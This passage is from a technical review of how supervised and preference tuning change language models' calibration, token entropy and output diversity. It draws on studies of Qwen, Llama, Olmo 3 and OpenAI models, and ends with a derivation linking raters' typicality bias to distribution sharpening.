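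*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed one Qwen3-8B model through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Reinforcement learning increased the overconfidence, but the model was already tuned and most of its overconfidence was there at the start. The reward came from correct answers, so human preferences played no part in this increase.

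### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models miscalibrated on both mathematics datasets. The same models were calibrated when they answered the questions immediately, so neither the subject nor tuning can be the cause of the miscalibration.

The theory predicts that calibration could fail here. Before a model has worked through a problem, it usually can't predict which answer it will reach or how often it would reach the same one, which is why the reasoning is useful. It therefore can't determine whether its confidence on the question needs correcting, or which first word would help.

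Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small LoRA adapter to predict the distribution of a model's final answers, right or wrong, directly from the question. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models in all three answer styles on GSM8K. Calibration errors were larger where the adapter's predictions were worse. Most of these cases involved reasoning, so the correlation could partly reflect some other effect of long answers. But the adapter also predicted the smallest model's full-sentence answers poorly, and that model was miscalibrated on them too, which is harder to explain by length.

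The base models that reasoned were underconfident, whereas tuned models are usually overconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's prediction is right, but its confidence is only 60%. If most questions are like this, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far too low. Random slips in long responses may contribute to the underconfidence. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes how entropy per step tends to rise as models generate longer texts, and finds that larger models accumulate this error at about the same rate as smaller ones.

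Sharpening would improve calibration in such a case. If the right answer has 60% of the probability and four wrong ones have 10% each, γ = 2.5 raises the right answer to 96%. In the Qwen3 results above, the tuned models were better calibrated than their base models when both reasoned first. So whether narrowing a distribution harms calibration depends on whether the model was already too confident.

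Reasoning can improve tuned models' calibration when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this in all 16 comparisons of models that answer questions about images, but reasoning usually made token probabilities less calibrated. For Gemma 3 4B on the mathematics test MathVista, the expected calibration error (ECE) of agreement fell from 0.521 to 0.268, while the ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.397 to 0.513. A token probability near the end of a response depends on the reasoning already written, so a model can assign high probability to a conclusion that another chain of reasoning would have contradicted.

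Longer reasoning can also leave models worse calibrated than shorter reasoning. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and larger reasoning budgets led to more overconfidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that on questions models got wrong at every reasoning depth, they became more confident in their wrong answers as they reasoned longer. From the lowest to the highest setting, ECE rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini but only 2 for Claude. Because these questions were selected for wrong answers, accuracy on them is zero, and any increase in confidence counts as worse calibration.

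### What the results say about sharpening

The loss-based theory's reason for expecting calibration no longer applies after reward-based training. The theory doesn't predict that a tuned model will be overconfident, or that a single γ will describe the error. Nakkiran and colleagues do expect maximizing a reward to produce overconfidence, but that is an intuition separate from the theory.

*Know When You're Wrong* supports this intuition by noting that repeated updates keep adding probability to tokens with even a slight reward advantage. The paper calls this sharpening, but strictly speaking it is a reward shift.

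With reasoning, the tuned models were mostly underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. These results don't rule out sharpening, because a single γ could fit both if the base models were more underconfident on GSM8K than on OpenMathInstruct-2. Ruling it out would take a question-by-question comparison of each base model with its tuned version, which the paper doesn't report.

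Nakkiran and colleagues also did not test other temperatures. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) did so for three tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A single fitted temperature generally gave better semantic calibration than a temperature of 1 or 0.5, and it also beat Xie and colleagues' token-by-token temperatures. Lamb and colleagues found that the token-by-token method overfitted to filler words, so its earlier success is weaker evidence against a single γ.

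This still doesn't test sharpening, because Lamb and colleagues fitted the temperature to correct answers and had no pretrained model for comparison. The tuned models were also already well calibrated on SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. Sharpening could leave calibration intact there if the base models were already nearly certain and right, but we can't tell without the base models' results.

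The theory may also apply to judgments that have no right answer. It compares the model's answers with what comes next in the training text, so a calibrated base model that answers "yes" 60% of the time would be predicting that 60% of comparable texts continue with "yes". Nakkiran and colleagues tested only questions with reference answers. They would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, where the reference answers contradict common misconceptions. If the theory extends to moral questions, a base model's lean roughly forecasts what people write, and any tuning that enlarges the lean, whether by sharpening or through a reward, makes that forecast less accurate.

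## Token entropy and the number of plausible continuations

Tuned models usually choose among fewer plausible next tokens than their base models do, sometimes several times fewer. Part of this narrowing seems to occur because tuning moves a model into an assistant's style of writing, in which the base model's text was already predictable. That would be a change of context, which can affect a judgment differently than sharpening does.

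### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowing with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. For a response of N tokens,

B = exp((H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N).

Here Hₜ is the entropy at position t in nats, averaged over the texts the model might have written up to that point.

Suppose a model chooses among four equally likely words, then between two, and then has only one option. The entropies are 1.386, 0.693 and 0 nats. They average 0.693, so the branching factor is 2. There are 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 possible responses, the same number as for a model with two equal options at each of three positions. The branching factor is therefore an average over positions and doesn't show where in the response the choices are.

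A low branching factor still leaves room for many different texts. With a branching factor of 1.2, a model has the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely 100-token responses. All of them could express the same opinion, so the branching factor is a poor guide to diversity of meaning.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, using nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. They computed entropy after this cut, so a position where one token has at least 90% counts as having a single option. For long responses, they instead averaged −log p over the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer. Their estimates rise with the number of samples, so the absolute values are lower bounds. Ratios between a base model and its tuned version should be more reliable.

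### Llama models before and after tuning

The main comparison covers base and chat versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters). The models answered MMLU questions, wrote text while avoiding banned words, and continued news stories, fictional plots and strings of random tokens.

The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the chat models, and about ten times on the random strings. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

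The paper reports that the number of plausible continuations falls from about 12 to 1.2, which is a fall in entropy from 2.48 to 0.18 nats. It is unclear which part of the response these figures describe, because the abstract gives them for the beginning of responses, while an appendix gives the same two numbers as averages.

Some of the gap could come from the chat templates, which only the chat models received and which Yun and colleagues found lower early entropy by themselves. The gap also nearly disappeared on MMLU's science and mathematics questions when the prompt included five worked examples and the temperature was 0.6. The branching factor there was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the chat version. A low temperature pushes every branching factor towards 1, so the worked examples may not have closed the gap. Either way, a two- to fivefold reduction isn't a fixed property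 of the weights.

The accuracy scores on these questions give a rough test of whether tuning acts like a lower temperature. Without nucleus sampling, the 70B base model scored 63.5% at a temperature of 1 and 74.0% at 0.6, while the chat model scored 75.9% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the base model's temperature closed most of the gap, as one would expect if tuning had sharpened its distribution with a γ of about 1.67. But almost any training that made unlikely tokens rarer would have a similar effect.

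The branching factor also tends to fall during a response, in both base and tuned models and even on random strings. Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued, whether or not it was tuned. So models become more predictable as they condition on their own text, and tuning mostly affects how low the branching factor is and how steeply it falls early in the response. Averages over whole responses will therefore depend partly on how long each model's responses are.

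*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) found lower token entropy in Llama 2 chat models than in their base models. The chat models had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which one narrowed the distribution.

### Nudging a base model

Yang and colleagues suspect that base models can already produce low-entropy continuations of a text, and that tuning steers them toward these by making openings such as "Sure" more likely. They tested this with a method called nudging. The base Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but wherever its most likely token had a low probability, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. The base model then continued from that word, with its weights unchanged.

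Most of the inserted words came early in the response. The branching factor dropped quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly on MMLU.

The experiment inserted words where the base model was least certain instead of giving every response the same opening, although the paper summarizes the result as the effect of a short assistant-style opening. This makes the drop harder to interpret, because an uncertain choice often settles what comes next, and entropy would probably have fallen after many of those positions anyway. A stricter control would insert words sampled from the base model at the same positions and measure how much less the branching factor dropped.

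Even so, the experiment is decent evidence that a base model can produce a narrow range of continuations when the preceding text warrants it. So training that only made such contexts more common would lower entropy without raising any probability to a power.

### How a change of style can change the answer

Suppose a base model continues a moral question as a forum post 90% of the time and as an assistant's reply 10% of the time. It answers "yes" in 30% of the forum posts and 80% of the assistant's replies, or 35% overall. If tuning makes it always reply as an assistant and changes nothing else, "yes" rises from 35% to 80%, and the entropy of the answer falls from 0.93 bits to 0.72. Sharpening would also have lowered the entropy, but made "yes" rarer.

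The raters in this example could have made "yes" more likely just by preferring the assistant's style, because that answer came with the style. In the log-odds equation, the change is a shift δ of about 2.0 with γ equal to 1. Someone who compared the rewards of "yes" and "no" within the assistant's style would find no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the reward had no effect.

A fairly direct test is to give the base model a prompt that already calls for an assistant's reply. If it then answers "yes" 80% of the time, the base model already had the bias but showed it only in that context. Anthropic's 2022 gender-bias comparison partly controlled for this, because its context-distilled starting models already wrote as assistants. A change of style is therefore a less plausible explanation for the bias that RLHF added.

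### How often tuning changes the top token

The idea that tuning mostly selects a style predates the branching-factor study. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing models token by token. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same query and response so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token.

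The chat model's token was also the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other models, tuned only with SFT, showed similarly few large changes. The changes were concentrated near the start of responses and in words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's style, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model.

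Given a fixed prompt with a system message and three example answers in an assistant's style, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their tuned versions on a mixed set of instructions. This result is stronger evidence than the token counts that tuning selects a style, because the prompt changed only the context, not the weights.

If chat tuning had only sharpened each of Llama 2's next-token distributions, the most likely token would have stayed the same at every position. It changed at 22.3% of positions, which is good evidence that tuning did more than this. Tuning could still have sharpened the distribution over whole responses, because that can change the most likely next token.

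The 77.7% is weaker evidence that tuning didn't change the model's judgments. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are almost fully determined by the preceding text, yet each counts as much as a token that decides between "Yes" and "No". Some words that Lin and colleagues class as stylistic also affect what the model decides, as when starting a reply with "I cannot" instead of "Here are" turns help into a refusal.

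### Narrowing by training stage

Imitation alone, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), can produce most of the narrowing. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of a public series of RLHFlow checkpoints on story writing. It was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after SFT, and 2.17 after further training with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. SFT accounts for about 87% of the fall in entropy. No one had compared responses at that stage, so a typicality bias in such comparisons can't explain that drop.

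The effects of SFT and DPO on the branching factor vary between models. For the 7B version of OLMo 2, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13B version, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) followed Mistral-7B through the two training stages that turned it into the chat model Zephyr. The results below are for 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten answers sampled per question for grouping.

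| | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |
| Questions with all ten answers in one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Average number of groups per question | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |

Token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 nats in a model trained with both SFT and DPO. Liu writes that DPO retains 66% of token entropy, but that percentage includes the loss from SFT. DPO retained 74% of the entropy left after SFT, and SFT caused about 30% of the total fall. The rise from 0% to 4% also covers both stages.

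The 4% is only eight questions. Liu calls the loss of diversity a collapse, which seems too strong for Zephyr, whose ten answers still formed eight groups on average.

The grouping is also crude. Liu put two answers together if they shared at least 40% of their distinct pairs of neighbouring characters. "It is safe to eat" and "It is not safe to eat" share 84%, so the method could count a model's contradictory answers as the same. It can also separate answers that agree but use different words, though for a study of judgments it is worse to group answers that disagree.

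Liu measured entropy along one greedy response per question and used only the ten most likely tokens at each position. The ten-token limit probably understates the base model's entropy the most, because a flatter distribution has more probability outside the top ten. The true fall in entropy may therefore have been larger.

Another series of checkpoints, Tülu 3, barely narrowed on the same questions. No question had all ten answers in one group before or after SFT, and only one did after DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The average number of groups rose slightly over those last stages, from 9.02 to 9.31. At the other extreme, the share of questions with a single group was 1.0% for the base Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for its tuned version, but without an intermediate checkpoint it is unclear which stage was responsible. The amount of narrowing from preference tuning apparently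 varies between models and depends heavily on the data and the training settings.

### Matching entropy with temperature

If tuning had sharpened each token's distribution with a single γ, the temperature that restored the base model's entropy on a given text would also restore all of the base model's probabilities on that text. Entropy is easier to measure than the full distribution, but matching it doesn't show that the probabilities match. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) gives an example in which the entropy matched but the distribution did not.

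One study compared the output of OLMo-1B, a base model, with Dolma, the public collection of text on which it was trained. It used short sequences from Dolma as prompts, usually three tokens long, and compared the next two tokens in the collection with the two that the model produced. It measured diversity with a conditional version of the Vendi score, which subtracts the entropy of the prompts from the entropy of the prompt–continuation pairs before taking the exponential. With 20,000 prompts, the score was about 339 for the real continuations and 297 for the model's at a temperature of 1.

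Raising the temperature to about 1.9 brought the model's score up to that of the real text, but only 93.0% of the generated continuations fell within the estimated range of the real ones. An independent language model also assigned the generated continuations lower probability, with an average −log p of 4.94 compared with 4.68 for the real text. The extra entropy came partly from continuations that don't belong in the collection.

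Wu and Farnia prefer to generate ten continuations per prompt and give more weight to the rarer kinds. This kept 97.9% within the range of the real text. However, the independent model gave the reweighted continuations an average −log p of 3.71, well below the real text's, so they were more predictable. By that measure, this method didn't reproduce the collection's distribution either.

The experiment has no direct bearing on tuning because it involved no tuned model. Its reference was also human text rather than a base model's output, so the 1.9 is not comparable to the 2.5 that repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models. The result does suggest that base models are already somewhat less varied than their training text. It also shows that a match in entropy proves little. For Zephyr, the equivalent test would be to find the temperature at which its entropy matches Mistral-7B's on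 the same text, then compare the two models' probabilities token by token.

A high temperature often fails because of the long tail of the distribution. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined 14 language models and found that a few acceptable tokens typically had most of the probability, while the other acceptable tokens were scattered among many unacceptable ones. Suppose one acceptable token has a probability of 90%, nine others have 1% each, and 10,000 unacceptable tokens share the last 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the unacceptable tokens together have 84% of the probability, and the nine acceptable alternatives have less than 8%.

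A model's answers can lack variety even when it ranks the tokens correctly. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to name a random US state, it ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones but spread its probability very unevenly among the valid ones. Keeping only as many top tokens as there were valid ones, and then raising the temperature, gave answers that were both valid and fully varied.

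Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open whether pretraining, instruction tuning or preference tuning causes this shape. It would be compatible with strict sharpening, because if a base model has a long tail of bad tokens, sharpening suppresses the tail and sampling at temperature γ restores it. Nonsense from a tuned model at a high temperature is therefore evidence against sharpening only if the base model produces less nonsense at temperature 1.

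## Output diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues used four measures to compare the diversity of complete responses, instead of single tokens, at each training stage of the 7B Olmo 3 models. Most of the loss in diversity had occurred by the end of SFT, before any training on preference data. This conflicts with the common view that preference tuning is to blame, a view that began with a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one of its models.

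### How RLHF got the blame

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered odd questions such as "are bugs real?" with nearly the same text every time, often giving a token more than 99% probability. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Janus borrowed the term "mode collapse" from work on image generators and attributed the collapse to RLHF.

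OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, as Janus noted in a correction. OpenAI later described the method as SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. So SFT can produce mode collapse, but human preferences still played a part, because the raters' scores determined which outputs were used. Those outputs probably came mostly from models that OpenAI had already tuned, so text-davinci-002 may also have inherited their tendencies.

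Janus argued that the collapse was more than the effect of a lower temperature, partly because text-davinci-002 ranked numbers in an order that looked unrelated to davinci's. Lowering the temperature keeps a model's ranking the same. But text-davinci-002 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so its ranking could differ from davinci's even if the collapse was only a drop in temperature.

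Janus's temperature experiment is better evidence. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense while still following the model's usual template. If tuning had sharpened the base model by a factor γ, text sampled at 1.9 should have been more orderly than the base model's if γ was above 1.9, and more varied if it was below. Nonsense within a fixed template fits neither case, although Janus tried very few prompts.

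A 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model didn't collapse to 97, and across four prompts for random numbers, the base model didn't have consistently higher entropy than the tuned ones. A commenter objected that token entropy can miss a collapse in meaning, as when every story ends at a wedding party.

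Kirk and others (2023) compared SFT with RLHF. They found that RLHF made summaries less diverse but made no meaningful difference for general instructions, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with LLaMA-7B and four preference-tuning methods. A combined diversity score was similar for all the methods, but the embedding distance was generally lower after preference tuning than after SFT.

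Both experiments are decent evidence that preference tuning can narrow the range of meanings in a model's outputs. But they use the SFT model as their baseline, so they can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* still introduces the loss of diversity as a side effect of preference learning, although it mentions instruction tuning soon afterwards.

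### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested topics. Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers.

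The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 responses from a finished model are equivalent to fewer than two distinct responses.

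In the Think line, SFT accounts for the whole net loss, since the effects of the two later stages cancel out. As with the RLHFlow checkpoints, a typicality bias in preference comparisons can't explain a loss that occurs before preference training. The more likely cause is the SFT data, about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The loss was between 45% and 80% on every task, including those whose test questions barely overlapped with the training data. That suggests the model learned a narrow way of answering rather than memorizing answers to particular questions.

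Human preferences could still have contributed indirectly. If preference tuning had made a teacher model's output less diverse, SFT on that output would pass the loss of diversity on to the student, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. Comparing the training stages shows when Olmo 3 lost its diversity, but not why its teachers' text was so uniform.

RL-Zero kept its diversity partly because the training changed the model so little. The original four RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. On stories, a language model acting as judge preferred their output to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero's diversity is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can bring a model up to the standard of a chat model without making its output less diverse.

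Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. They inserted an empty reasoning block to make the Think models skip their reasoning, and concluded that diversity didn't recover. This is right for most tasks but seems too strong for summaries. On the TL;DR task, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning raised the final model's embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38%, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries.

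### The Instruct line's detour

The −38 in the table's Instruct row combines the effects of two rounds of SFT, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think-SFT checkpoint. The first round, Think's SFT, reduced diversity from the base model's 100% to 38%, and the second, Instruct's own SFT, raised it to 62%. Diversity then fell to 39% after DPO and finally to 34%.

The second round's data came from more sources, including several GPT models, and left out the reasoning traces. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data explains the recovery, though they acknowledge that retraining an already narrowed model may have different effects from training a fresh one. Without an Instruct model trained directly from the base model, we can't tell how much of the base model's diversity the Instruct data would have removed.

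DPO removed 23 points of diversity in the Instruct line, or 37% of what was left, and 4 points in the Think line, or about 11%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had little more to lose, since its preferred and rejected responses were already alike. But the Instruct DPO data also had more pairs than the Think data, and added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. It's also possible that the diversity regained during the second round of SFT was easy to undo. Running both DPO datasets on both SFT checkpoints would help separate these explanations.

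This is the best evidence from Olmo 3 that preference tuning narrows the range of meanings in a model's outputs, but it shows little about human raters' tastes, because a model made at least some of the judgments. The effect also varied by task. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

### SFT can widen a distribution as well as narrow it

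Skobelev and colleagues explain how SFT can have either effect. They measure diversity with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ².

They then divide the model's collision probability by that of the target distribution, which the training examples come from. Suppose 60%, 30% and 10% of people choose the three answers to a survey question, so C is 0.46. A model that gives them 90%, 8% and 2% has a C of 0.82 and a ratio of 1.78, so it is too narrow. A model that gives them 40%, 35% and 25% has a ratio of 0.75, so it is too diverse, or over-dispersed.

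If one trained the same model many times on fresh samples, the average gap would be

E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ.

Here q is the trained model's distribution, bᵢ is its average error on answer i, and the variance measures how much the trained models differ from one another. The first two terms can't be negative, so they can only increase narrowness. The third can be positive or negative. If the target is 80–20 and a barely trained model is still at 50–50, the errors are −0.3 and +0.3. The second term is then 0.18 and the third is −0.36, so the model is over-dispersed by 0.18.

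Small transformers trained on artificial languages showed gaps in both directions. Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on real survey answers. Three of the four were too narrow at first, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough examples, the ratios for all four came close to 1 on all three surveys. On human solutions to programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1. At least one instruction-tuned model was therefore more varied than human programmers before fine-tuning. It may still have been less varied than its base model, which they didn't test.

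They also prove that the gap in collision probability is at most √KL(p ‖ q), so a model that fits its target well enough must have about the right diversity. The bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.1 nats still allows a gap of 0.32. A model can also have the right diversity without fitting its target. If it answered the survey question above with 10%, 30% and 60%, its ratio would be exactly 1, but its most likely answer would differ from the target's.

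Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that more SFT examples made models' outputs less diverse, which looks like the opposite result. They asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured the entropy of features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Models that fitted the instruction data better wrote less varied stories.

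The two results are compatible if SFT pulls a model's output diversity towards that of its training data, because survey answers from thousands of people tend to be more varied than instruction datasets. Olmo 3 is also consistent with this account, since two teachers reduced the model's output diversity and a broader mix increased it again.

Springer and colleagues also found that the variety of stories increased with model size among base models but decreased among instruction-tuned models. They suggest that larger models fit the narrow data more closely. But this comparison used the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models, which had also gone through preference tuning, so SFT may not be the only cause.

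None of this requires sharpening, because SFT pulls a model towards its training examples whether or not the base model already leaned that way. If a base model answers "yes" 60% of the time and its teachers answer "no" 90% of the time, enough SFT will make it give "no" a higher probability than it originally gave "yes".

### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the diversity lost because models gave fewer wrong answers from the diversity lost among correct answers. They call the second kind of loss "genuine narrowing".

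By their figures, 83% of the loss was genuine on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. The share was 57–64% on mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test.

They don't give the formula behind these percentages, and their published averages suggest higher percentages. On MBPP, the distance among all responses fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.202. Among correct responses it fell from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132, or 65% of the drop among all responses. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct on MBPP, and 95% and 91% for the two models on IFEval. IFEval still shows much more genuine narrowing than the programming tasks, but the loss of diversity on MBPP may not come mostly from removing errors.

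The correct responses also come from different problems for different models. A problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, and about 19% of the base model's MBPP answers were correct. The base model's average therefore probably leans towards easier problems, where correct solutions may differ less. If so, the comparison understates the narrowing. A measure of program structure, based on the syntax trees of correct MBPP solutions, also fell, from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct.

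IFEval is the most relevant of the six to judgments. Its checker tests only the format of a response, such as whether it has the required number of paragraphs. Removing the responses that fail therefore has little effect on what the remaining ones say, and nearly all of the narrowing remains.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked instead how many different usable outputs a model produces. They turned 108 programming problems into open-ended tasks, which specified a program's input but not what it should compute. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on all the inputs. The simplest form of their measure is

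effective diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs generated.

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 100 programs. Twenty of the base model's programs run, and all 20 do different things. Eighty of the tuned model's programs run, with 40 different behaviours. The tuned model has the higher effective diversity, 0.40 against 0.20, although only half of its valid programs are distinct.

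Shypula and colleagues found roughly the same thing in Llama models and their tuned versions. Preference-tuned models had greater effective diversity than base or SFT models in both code and stories, but their valid programs, taken alone, were less diverse.

To compare sets of different sizes, Shypula and colleagues used a second score, the share of pairs that differ. The published formula for code counts a working program and a broken one as different, so unreliability can raise the score. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and programs that crashed the other half would score about 0.5. The formula for stories avoids this problem by multiplying by the quality of both stories, but it relies on GPT-4.1 mini to rate quality and similarity.

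Effective diversity is probably the right measure for someone who wants 40 ideas, but it is less useful for explaining a judgment bias. Both "yes" and "no" are valid answers to a moral dilemma, so tuning has no broken outputs to replace, and only the narrowing among valid answers matters.

### More varied wording with fewer ideas

The distinct n-gram score rose from the base model to the final model on 10 of the 15 tasks in both the Think and Instruct lines. On story prompts, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

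Sharpening can produce this combination in principle. Suppose a model starts a story about a lighthouse 60% of the time, in one of four equally likely wordings, and about a shipwreck 40% of the time, always in the same words. Sharpening each token with γ = 2.5 raises the probability of the lighthouse to 73%. The entropy of the topic falls from 0.97 to 0.84 bits, but the average entropy of the wording within a topic rises from 1.20 to 1.47 bits, because the model now picks the topic with more wordings more often.

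Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduced variety in wording by 18% on average and embedding distance by 11%. The wording score fell on 14 of the 15 tasks. Lowering the temperature therefore reduced variety in wording more than variety in meaning, whereas tuning mostly increased variety in wording and reduced variety in meaning.

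This is fairly good evidence that Olmo 3's tuning did more than sharpen each token's distribution. The test is imperfect because the two settings also differed in top-p, the share of probability from which the model may sample. Top-p was 0.7 at the higher temperature and 0.95 at the lower one, which probably hid part of the effect of lowering the temperature. The comparison also covers only a modest γ of about 1.67, and sharpening whole responses could have a different effect.

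The rise in wording variety may be partly an artefact. The score pools all 16 responses, so repetition within a single response lowers it, as does repetition between responses. Base models often get stuck in loops at low temperatures. In the 2023 follow-up on OpenAI's models, davinci repeated the same few sentences in several of ten samples at a temperature of 0.3. If Olmo 3's base model looped in its stories, tuning could have raised the score just by stopping the loops. Calculating the score separately for each response would show whether this happened.

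Where the wording did become more varied, the SFT data is a simpler explanation than sharpening. Most of the rise on stories came during Think's SFT, when the score went from 0.23 to 0.73. A model trained to imitate teachers that use large vocabularies but reuse a few plots would learn both habits.

### Contested questions

PRISM, whose prompts include contested topics, comes closest of the 15 tasks to testing for a judgment bias. On these prompts, the final models of both lines kept only 22% of the base model's embedding distance, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Karouzos and colleagues warn that such narrowing could impose one perspective on questions where people reasonably disagree.

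But their measure of contradiction barely changed in the Think line. They computed it with a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A score of 1 is neutral, and a higher score means that responses contradict each other more often than they agree. On PRISM, the score was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for the final Think model and 0.95 for the final Instruct model. Think's responses had become much more alike by embedding distance but still made conflicting claims.

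Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these conflicts reflect different opinions or incoherence. The classifier also compares the first sentence of one response with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. The responses average about 700 words, so many of those pairs probably have little to do with each other.

Embedding distance mostly reflects topic, so sixteen essays on the death penalty could lie close together even if eight supported it and eight opposed it. They could also all take the same side but argue for it in very different ways. To measure how tuning changed the model's lean, one would have to record which side each response takes before and after each stage.

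## Raters' preference for typical text

Strict sharpening needs a reward that rises with the base model's probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters provide one because people tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. They call this typicality bias and consider it a basic cause of mode collapse. Their derivation is sound, and the ratings they analysed favour likely text. It is much less certain that the bias is strong enough to explain how much tuning narrows a model's output, or that it affects judgments as well as jokes.

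The idea that raters prefer typical text has some support in psychology. People come to like things they have seen before (the mere-exposure effect), and they tend to judge statements that are easy to read as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues use a base model's log-probability as a stand-in for familiarity, because pretraining leads the model to assign high probability to ordinary text.

### From a taste for familiar text to γ

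They split the reward into three parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + ε.

Here r_true is the quality that raters mean to reward, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the optimum of the RLHF objective gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β)

= π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

The ε drops out because it multiplies every response's probability by the same factor. The exponent is γ = 1 + α/β, so any positive α sharpens the reference distribution, and a weaker KL penalty sharpens it more.

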